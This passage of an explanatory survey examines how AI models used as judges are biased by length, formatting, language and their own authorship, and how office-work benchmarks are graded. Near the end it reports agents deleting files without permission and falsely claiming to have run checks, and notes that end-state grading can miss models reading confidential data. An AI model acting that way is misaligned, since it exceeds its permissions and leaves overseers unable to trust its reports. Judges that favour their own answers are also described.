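LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting, for example, that explaining the steps in a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better. Tone raises the same problem. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them. Correcting for tone would treat following that request as a matter of style.

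Experiments that vary length at random can settle questions that the regressions cannot. LMSYS hoped to run such trials, and Soumik did so on a small scale by expanding and cutting answers. Every judge strongly preferred the complete answer to the cut one, so at least part of the judges' apparent preference for length is a preference for completeness. On exam questions, whether to correct for style matters little, since Remeli and Hardt's corrections hardly changed the ranking.

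The ordinary ranking predicts which model's answers people will choose as written, while a style-controlled ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers looked alike. The style-controlled ranking is more useful to someone who plans to tell the model how long its answers should be.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Another approach is to improve the verdicts themselves rather than correct the scores afterwards with a regression. Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight corrections, which included swapping the order of the answers, scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step, and polling several judges. The most successful correction combined the first three of these. The table shows how it affected agreement with people on MT-Bench and length bias on the expanded answers.

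| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |

The improvements for Claude and Flash were statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Flash performed best, at about $0.001 per verdict, a fifteenth of Claude's price. But four of the five judges became more favourable to long answers under the combined prompt, including two that had shown no clear preference before. The direction of length bias depends on both the prompt and the judge.

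The combined prompt also left formatting bias almost unchanged for Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.74) and slightly raised it for Claude (+0.73). Less biased verdicts therefore cannot explain the improved agreement with people. Flash and Llama probably improved partly because they called more ties, which brought their share of ties closer to people's. An evaluator who measures only agreement with people can miss that a correction has made a bias worse.

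Without the other two changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced formatting bias from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on the same benchmark from 66.5% to 53.5%. No correction consistently reduced length bias.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Soumik tested a weaker version of this, in which one judge scored all five criteria in a single reply. This approach changed agreement on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

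### Finding biases from disagreements

All these experiments start with a feature that researchers already suspect of biasing judges. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University in Seoul, instead starts with cases where judges and people disagree, and searches them for features that might explain the disagreement. The team then takes cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrites an answer to add one such feature, and measures how much the judge's decision shifts. Finally, it uses a regression to subtract the estimated effect from the judge's preferences, without any retraining.

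EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes experiments based on 1,830 disagreements in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites and, in a separate test, in 36.6% of cases where the length changed.

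GPT-4o had seemed almost neutral about both features in Soumik's tests, but Soumik's score is a net figure, in which a preference for Markdown on one topic can cancel a preference for prose on another, while a reversal rate counts changed verdicts. The 39.4% may overstate the effect of the list format itself, because rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may also add content or length, and some verdicts would change on a second reading even if the answers stayed the same.

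The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts in preference that the biases had caused. That is a useful improvement for a judge in regular use, but roughly two thirds of the shifts remained, so an evaluator can't assume that a corrected judge is unbiased.

### Answers in different languages

Translation allows a similar experiment, because it changes an answer's language but keeps its meaning. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

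One test paired an answer in English with one in another language, such as Korean. The researchers compared a judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct with its accuracy when the Korean one was. Both cases require the judge to read the same two languages, so a judge without a language preference should do equally well in each. If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, its bias towards English is 20 percentage points.

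Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, their preferences differed. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a specialised multilingual judge, almost always favoured the other language. Overall, the language of the answers affected verdicts more than the language of the question did.

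One possible explanation is that judges prefer text that is easy for them to predict, and English is the most common language in their training data. The researchers tested this with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, perplexity correlated only modestly with its preferences, at about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same, so familiarity explains only part of the bias.

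A preference for English can't affect a ranking if all the models answer in the same language. But judges were also less accurate in some languages than in others, even when both answers were in the same language. They did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and a small Qwen model did little better than guessing. The gap between languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and larger in subjects such as psychology and business. Even if its errors are random, a judge that picks the better answer 55% of the time needs about 36 times as many verdicts to detect a small lead as one that picks it 80% of the time.

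## Experiments on judges that favour their own answers

### When favouring one's own answer is a bias

Many rankings include the judge, or other models from the same company, among the competitors, so a judge that favours its own answers would raise its own position. Counting how often the judge picks its own answers can't reveal this bias, because a strong model should win often. If GPT-5 wrote the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, a fair judge would pick GPT-5 about 70 times, even if the judge was GPT-5 itself.

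Researchers therefore define self-preference as a model judge favouring its own answers more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from related models, usually ones from the same company.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it in 60 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. It has picked itself 75 times, five too many. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this surplus into two parts:

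surplus = (1 − w) · u − w · (1 − v)

Here w is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, v is how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs, and u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. In the example, the surplus is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.143, or 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The judge wrongly picked its own answer 15 times and wrongly rejected it 10 times. A judge can have a surplus of zero and still give itself many undeserved wins, so several recent studies focus on u.

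### Deciding which answer was better

Measuring u requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as human votes. In Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them. For example, if voters picked a model's answers in 40% of battles, a 70% increase would mean that the model, as judge, picked them in 68%.

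Some of this large gap may have other causes. A judge that calls fewer ties than voters do will pick every model's answers more often, including its own. Judges and voters also favour different qualities in answers. Even the study's unanimous verdicts matched the voter only 60.6% of the time, which authorship alone can't explain, because at most two of the twelve judges can have written the answers in any one battle. When such disagreement happens to benefit the judge's own answers, it shows up as self-preference in a comparison with votes.

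Self-preference is also hard to measure when judges give marks out of ten, because models and people may use the scale differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise studies that assume they use it in the same way. A judge that gives every model, including itself, a point more than people do would seem to favour itself. Their statistical method estimates self-preference separately from differences in quality.

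Other models can replace the human voters. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for an answer's true quality. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this work, taking as the gold judgment the majority vote of three models unrelated to the judge and its opponents. This method is cheap and suits open-ended requests, but it misses any bias that the three models share with the judge.

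Tasks whose answers can be checked avoid both problems. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, programming tasks and MMLU's exam questions. Stronger models picked their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. Judges still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong. Strong models were wrong less often, but when they were, they showed this tendency more than weak models did.

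### Self-preference or guesswork

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be guessing. It got the question wrong, so it probably doesn't know the right answer, and a judge that chooses at random between two answers will pick its own half the time.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the opponent's correct answer. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 33% of the time, only the difference of seven percentage points can be self-preference. For open-ended requests, "wrong" meant worse according to the gold judgments.

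They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. They also report a figure of 89.6%, but describe it in two ways. In the abstract, it refers to the findings that stayed significant, while in the introduction it is the average share of the measured self-preference explained by the judges' uncertainty. The individual results fit the introduction better, since in eleven of them, from two datasets, the control removed an average of 87% of the effect.

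The averages hide a pattern, which is clearest for six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, on the AlpacaEval instructions.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Picked its own answer when it was worse | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

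The smallest judge looks the most biased without the control, but adding the control shows that it is guessing and that the largest judge favours its own answers most. This supports the finding of Chen, Wei and colleagues that strong models favour themselves more when they are wrong, and casts doubt mainly on the evidence about weak models.

The control is imperfect because it assumes that the two worse answers are equally bad. A 32-billion-parameter model may lose by a small margin where its replacement loses by a large one, and a fair judge would then be more likely to pick the first answer wrongly. This could account for some of the rise with model size.

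### Criteria that a program can check

Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their judges decided whether each answer met a list of yes-or-no criteria, rather than choosing between answers.

Two of the three benchmarks have ground truth. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. In LiveCodeBench, a model writes a program, and each criterion is a test that the program has to pass. Pombal and colleagues used 177 of its problems, with 5,685 tests.

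All twelve models wrote answers and judged everyone's. The researchers took the criteria that an answer failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. The self-preference ratio is

rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. The family ratio uses answers from related models instead of the judge's own. The third benchmark, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria. It has no ground truth, so the majority verdict of five large judges served as the reference.

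| Judge | LiveCodeBench, own answers | LiveCodeBench, relatives' answers | IFEval, own answers | HealthBench, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

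On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1 for their own answers. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge can reach that ratio with few errors, for example by wrongly passing 0.5% of the failed tests in other models' programs and 10% of those in its own. The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues report a significant result for only two.

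A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. A program from GPT-5 might fail on one rare input, while a program from a small model might not run at all. The researchers therefore sorted the programs into four groups by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and calculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio dropped to 1.13 among the programs hardest to judge, so some of its apparent self-preference probably came from subtle bugs.

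On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also ran a test much like Roytburg's, using only criteria that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.30 times as often as GPT-OSS 120B's and 1.46 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A strong judge therefore still favoured its own answers under this kind of control too, although in this test a vote among judges decided what counted as a failure.

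Such a bias can change a ranking. After allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did. It was already eight points ahead of the second model, so this only exaggerated its lead. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points. Adding its deviations to the reference scores of all twelve models moves it from tenth place to fifth, partly because it gave several competitors low marks.

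Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy.

### Answers of equal quality

A model can also favour its own answers when none of the answers contains a mistake, for example when the task is to write a travel plan. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by looking for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

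Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a score of −0.23.

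Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Seven of the 20 were poor judges that chose the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the gap in quality was large. Among the other 13, six scored above +0.08, four scored below −0.08, and three were in between. Being a good judge or writing good answers did not make a model neutral.

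The pairs were less equal than the threshold of 0.25 suggests, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs. Those pairs were deliberately close, so agreement should be higher overall. The paper's breakdown by type of task is not usable because it gives one Qwen model at least +0.34 on each of the three main types, which made up 86% of the instructions, but only +0.12 overall.

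The baseline also removes less of a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, than Yang and colleagues intend. Their definition counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge's tastes are. A judge that likes lists and writes them will get a positive score even if authorship plays no part, and one that writes briefly but prefers long answers will get a negative score. The scores measure whether a judge favours answers like its own, which is enough to distort a ranking, but they don't identify the reason.

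On open-ended work, Yang's results are fairly close to those of Pombal and colleagues on HealthBench. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B favoured themselves in both studies. The larger Llama models favoured others in both, although the versions differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others in Yang's study and showed no clear preference on HealthBench.

On programming tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to miss a failure in its own work. The two findings are compatible, because a model can prefer other models' prose and still overlook a bug in its own program. Han and Kim found that newer Claude judges rated Anthropic's systems more highly than voters did, but this doesn't contradict either finding, because their study measured preference for a company's models and used votes as the standard.

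In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did better than chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from those by people and other models. Fine-tuning models changed how well they recognised their own text, and their self-preference rose in proportion to that recognition. Further experiments did not find a simpler explanation for the link.

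In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed familiarity as the cause. They found that judges give higher marks than people do to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own answers usually fit that description, so they benefit the most. If this is the whole explanation, a judge should favour another model's answer just as much when it is equally predictable.

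A comment under a forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests a third possible explanation. To mark an answer, a judge has to work out the correct answer for itself. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later mark "Sydney" as correct. It would also mark "Sydney" as correct if another author with the same false belief had written it, so a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them or finding the text familiar.

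Pombal and colleagues tested the first two explanations on nine open-weight judges. To test familiarity, they compared a judge's own programs with other models' programs among the quarter of programs that the judge found easiest to predict. The self-preference ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity can't be the full explanation. The same comparison on HealthBench gave 1.03, which is uninformative because these nine judges averaged about 1 there anyway.

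To test recognition, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the recognition account but doesn't prove it. A judge may recognise a program because it would solve the problem the same way, in which case it would also make the same mistake.

Recognition is the explanation with the best experimental support, because Panickssery and colleagues changed it directly and self-preference changed too. But they studied summaries, and the models they used are now old. On tasks with right answers, shared mistakes probably contribute as well. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio was higher for GPT-5's programs than for its own, which is easier to explain if two models from one company miss similar mistakes than if each favours output it recognises as its own. Both models were also among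 the strongest programmers in the group, so part of the result may be due to their bugs being subtle.

### Preference leakage

Stopping models from judging their own answers removes direct self-preference from a ranking, but a judge can still favour related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to miss a failure in a related model's programs as in those of unrelated models.

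A model can also resemble the judge without coming from the same company. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges can favour models trained on text the judges generated, a problem they named in *Preference Leakage*.

Suppose a small company trains model A on 50,000 answers from GPT-5, and a leaderboard uses GPT-5 as the judge but doesn't list it, so no model judges its own answers. Model A has still learned GPT-5's phrasing, layout and way of explaining things, and possibly some of its errors. If GPT-5 favours these features enough to raise model A's win rate from 50% to 55%, model A gains 35 Elo points. A rival trained on human writing or on another model's answers doesn't get this benefit.

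Excluding models related to the judge is harder than excluding the judge itself, because companies rarely publish the full sources of their training data. Pombal and colleagues think that most models are related to some degree through shared training data, and they consider how to measure this an open question. Hidden relationships can also make a judge's self-preference look smaller than it is, because the judge will also favour any "unrelated" models in the comparison group that learned from its output.

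An evaluator who suspects leakage can have judges from several companies compare the same pairs of answers. If a model does much better under one judge than under the rest, leakage is a possible cause, though a difference in the judges' preferences would produce the same result. If all the judges' developers trained on similar data, the comparison may not reveal leakage, a weakness that human votes don't have.

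### Attempts to reduce self-preference

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising who wrote an answer should reduce it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng altered the wording of answers before the judge saw them. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Judges may therefore recognise or agree with the content of their own answers, as well as recognising the style.

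More reasoning has not reliably reduced judges' bias towards their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this benefit when they controlled for guessing, and Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. On IFEval, 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were correct at its high reasoning setting, up from 84%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The confidence intervals of the two ratios overlap, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a reduction.

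Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the question. They asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller.

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored each one or checked it against criteria. Judges may recognise their own answer more easily when it appears next to another model's.

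Panels of judges reduce the bias further. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench with the majority verdict of five judges from different companies, the ratio for GPT-5's own programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The ratio also fell significantly for three of the other four judges. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant. The remaining bias comes partly from shared errors, because the judges often marked the same failed tests as passed. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most also lowered self-preference on IFEval, but it leaves fewer criteria for ranking models.

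In a ranking based on battles, a panel helps mainly because it dilutes each judge's bias. A judge that raises its own win rate from 50% to 60% gains 70 Elo points if it decides every battle. If ten judges share the battles equally and only this one is biased, its win rate rises to 51% and it gains seven points. If three of the ten come from its family and favour it by the same amount, it gains 21 points.

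## Simulated office work, graded by judges or by end states

Most people can compare two chatbot answers in a minute or two. Comparing two financial models or legal memos takes longer and requires someone from the profession, so human votes on office work are scarce and expensive. Some evaluators have replaced these experts with model judges, which compare the finished files. Others have models work in simulated software, where a program can check the result.

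### OpenAI's experts and its automatic grader

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well models do paid office work. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the test's 1,320 tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They cover 44 occupations, and OpenAI published five tasks for each, 220 in total. In one public task, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, monitor and amplifier.

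Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's on the same task, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, at least as good as the professional's on 47% to 48% of the public tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 did better than Claude on accuracy and following instructions. Claude's lead came partly from polished formatting, so presentation can sway experts as well as model judges.

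OpenAI also built an experimental automatic grader. It agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. This five-point gap in agreement implies a larger gap in accuracy if there are no ties and everyone makes independent errors in picking the better piece of work. Under those assumptions, the experts would be right 82.4% of the time and the grader 74.7%, a difference of nearly eight points.

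### From one judge to three

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built GDPval-AA to rank any model on the 220 public tasks without paying experts. Each model works in a harness called Stirrup, where it can run code, search the web, look at images and submit files. A judge then compares the files two models submitted for the same task, without seeing the models' names.

The table lists the main changes to GDPval-AA in 2026, based mostly on the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

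| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | GDPval-AA joins the company's Intelligence Index, with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge | To cover real-world knowledge work |
| By April | Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes the judge | Google was retiring the earlier version |
| June | Version 2 has three judges, sets human experts at 1,000 points and allows 250 steps per task instead of 100 | Longer tasks, and less dependence on one judge |
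| September | Newer models replace the three judges | To keep the panel current |
| September | Version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points and adds a term for judge quality | None |
| October | GDPval-AA leaves the index but continues as a separate ranking | None |

The three current judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A program draws one of them for each comparison, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias but doesn't let the other two correct its mistakes. Comparisons that involve audio or video always go to Gemini, so those tasks still depend on a single judge.

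The switch to a panel seems to have changed little at the top. Systems-analysis.ru lists Claude Opus 4.8 121 points above GPT-5.5 on the original leaderboard and 107 points above it in version 2, which correspond to expected win rates of 67% and 65%. But this is only one pair of models, and version 2 also changed the step limit and the software available to the models.

### Ethan Mollick's criticism

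Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, objected to the ranking in April 2026. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), he wrote that it was "not a good benchmark and needs to stop being reported". He argued that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing".

That criticism of the judge goes too far. Some of the judged rankings in earlier sections came close to human votes or exam scores, although others did not. The Gemini judge also didn't put Google first. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA Benchmark Criticized* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led at the time with 1,753 points, 79 more than GPT-5.4. Gemini may still have given Google's models more points than they deserved without lifting one to first place.

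His point about public questions is stronger. If a developer trains a model on the 220 published tasks, deliberately or by accident, the model will do better on them than on new tasks. Adding judges doesn't correct for this, because the model's work on the published tasks really is better.

Mollick criticised version 2 in June as well. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that AI models were still judging each other on public questions, and that it was unclear how the human rating had been worked out. The second objection matters because very strong conclusions depend on the human rating. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,638 points in version 2, 638 more than the human experts, which on the Elo scale means its work would beat an expert's 97.5% of the time. To confirm that figure, experts would have to compare the model's work directly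 with human work, as they did for OpenAI.

Version 2.1 avoids the question by using a DeepSeek model, instead of the human experts, as the fixed point. The order of the models stays the same, but the scores no longer show how a model compares with a professional. The ranking's weight in the index fell from 20% in June to 10% in September and zero in October. Artificial Analysis does not link any of these changes to Mollick in its version history. It still uses a single Google judge, Gemini 4 Argon, for Code2Video-AA, a test of short product videos.

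### AA-Briefcase

Two days after Mollick's second criticism, Artificial Analysis released a test with private tasks. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks between them. People who had worked at companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing them. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including email and Slack exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. An AI model might have to build a financial model or a board presentation from this material. Unlike in GDPval-AA, it has no internet access.

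The files a model submits go through three kinds of check:

- In the rubric check, a judge decides whether the work meets each of a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as reaching the right conclusion or meeting a requirement hidden in the source files.
- In the comparison of analytical quality, a judge picks the more thorough and better supported of two models' submissions.
- In the comparison of presentation, a judge picks the more professional-looking one.

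The rubric is meant to catch work that looks good but is wrong. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric score, yet it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Comparing the models' work on those tasks would still have produced winners, without showing that all of it was poor.

Presentation depends partly on habits that have little to do with analysis, such as looking at images of files before submitting them. Claude Fable 5 did this an average of 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did it about once every ten tasks. The two leaders on presentation were among the models that checked their work most often.

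The rubric judge also doesn't see the source files that a submission cites, and it is instructed to check only whether a citation is present, specific and well formed. A convincing reference to a meeting that never took place could pass. For a separate test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis has one judge list claims that the source documents don't support and a second judge try to dismiss each one. One serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero. The company added this check after experts told Harvey, the legal AI firm behind the test, that such fabrications often decided which of two otherwise thorough documents they preferred.

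Each kind of check has a panel of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As in GDPval-AA, one judge decides each case. The same judge grades every model on a given rubric criterion.

Claude models hold the first six places in the current ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which raises the question of whether the Claude judge favours models from its own family. If this judge, which decides a third of the comparisons, chose Claude models 60% of the time in otherwise even matches, their overall win rate would rise from 50% to 53.3%, a gain of about 23 Elo points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in first place, is 82 points ahead of the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder Full. Family preference would have to be much stronger than in this example, or shared by the other judges, to explain the whole lead.

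The two rankings of office work differ a good deal, although the same three models judge the comparisons in both. Kimi K3.1 Pro is third on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, ten points behind the leader, but twelfth on AA-Briefcase, 139 points behind. Possible reasons include AA-Briefcase's rubric, larger number of files and private tasks. The gap alone doesn't show that anyone trained on the public tasks.

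Neither ranking now includes human experts. *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Mollick asked for human scores on AA-Briefcase too, and that the first release had none. The rubric gives some idea of the work's absolute quality, but it doesn't show how many criteria a competent professional would meet in the same time.

### Crowd-BT and the quality of a judge

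Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed only how the company calculates ratings. It replaced the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with Crowd-BT, which allows for annotators who make mistakes. In its standard form, Crowd-BT starts from p, A's chance of beating B under the ordinary model, and adds the quality of the judge, η:

P(judge prefers A to B) = η · p + (1 − η) · (1 − p)

A judge with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, and one with η = 0.5 chooses at random with equal odds. With η = 0.9, the judge gives the opposite verdict one time in ten.

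For example, suppose A should beat B 95% of the time. A judge with η = 0.9 picks A in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of comparisons. From these results, the ordinary model would estimate a lead of 315 Elo points, while Crowd-BT recovers the true lead of 512. The correction is smaller for close matches. If A should win 60% of the time, the judge picks it 58% of the time, and Crowd-BT raises the estimated lead from 56 points to 70.

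The judge-aware model of Xu, Tan and colleagues, described earlier, multiplies the difference in strength by the judge's reliability, so even a poor judge gets a very uneven match right. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, a judge makes careless errors at the same rate however far apart the models are, which keeps a few odd verdicts from pulling down a model that wins nearly all its comparisons.

Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgments, separately for each kind of comparison. The change shifted the scores but mostly preserved the order of the models, as expected, because allowing for random errors widens the gaps between models without reversing any of them. Like the judge-aware model, Crowd-BT can't correct a bias that the judges share.

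The rubric results go through the same calculation. A program turns them into artificial matches between models and decides each match by a fixed rule, and the company sets η to 1 for these matches. But a judge originally decided each criterion, and setting η to 1 doesn't account for the judge's errors.

### Checking the end state

AutomationBench-AA, also from Artificial Analysis, uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, a test by the automation company Zapier. Models work in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and have up to 50 turns to complete a task. Afterwards, a program inspects the state of the simulated software, so no judge is needed.

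The program checks whether the model has met the objectives, which are conditions that start out false, without breaking the guardrails, which are conditions that start out true. The score for a task is the share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail.

Suppose a customer is owed a refund. The objectives might be to record the refund, email the customer, close the support ticket and inform the accounts team. A guardrail might be that no other customer receives an email. A model that does everything except inform the accounts team scores 75%. If it also emails the wrong customer, it scores zero. A model that does nothing also scores zero because it completes no objectives, even though it breaks no guardrail.

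The guardrails can change how models rank. Suppose model A completes 80% of objectives and breaks a guardrail on 10% of tasks, while model B completes 75% and breaks one on 1%. If each model breaks guardrails equally often on easy and hard tasks, A scores 72% and B about 74%. A judge comparing their final reports might well prefer A, since an email to the wrong customer may not appear in the report. Grading by end states is therefore well suited to catching rare, serious mistakes, which hardly affect a rating based on comparisons.

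### What end-state checks miss

An end-state check covers only the conditions that someone thought to write down. If none of them requires the archive to still exist, a model can delete it and still get full marks. The check also doesn't cover how the model reached the goal. A model that reads confidential salaries while booking a meeting leaves the calendar in the same state as one that doesn't. A later section covers models that cheat to reach a goal.

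Grading by end state can also miss false statements to the user. Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026 compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not run. A guardrail can catch the deletion but not a false claim in a closing message, because the claim changes no records in the software.

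Checking programs can also fail good work. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on a scientific coding test from 60 seconds to 300 because the shorter limit had failed correct but slow code. Its legal test counts a document with a slightly wrong filename as missing, while Harvey's own version of the test is less strict. These errors affect models unequally, since some get filenames wrong more often than others.

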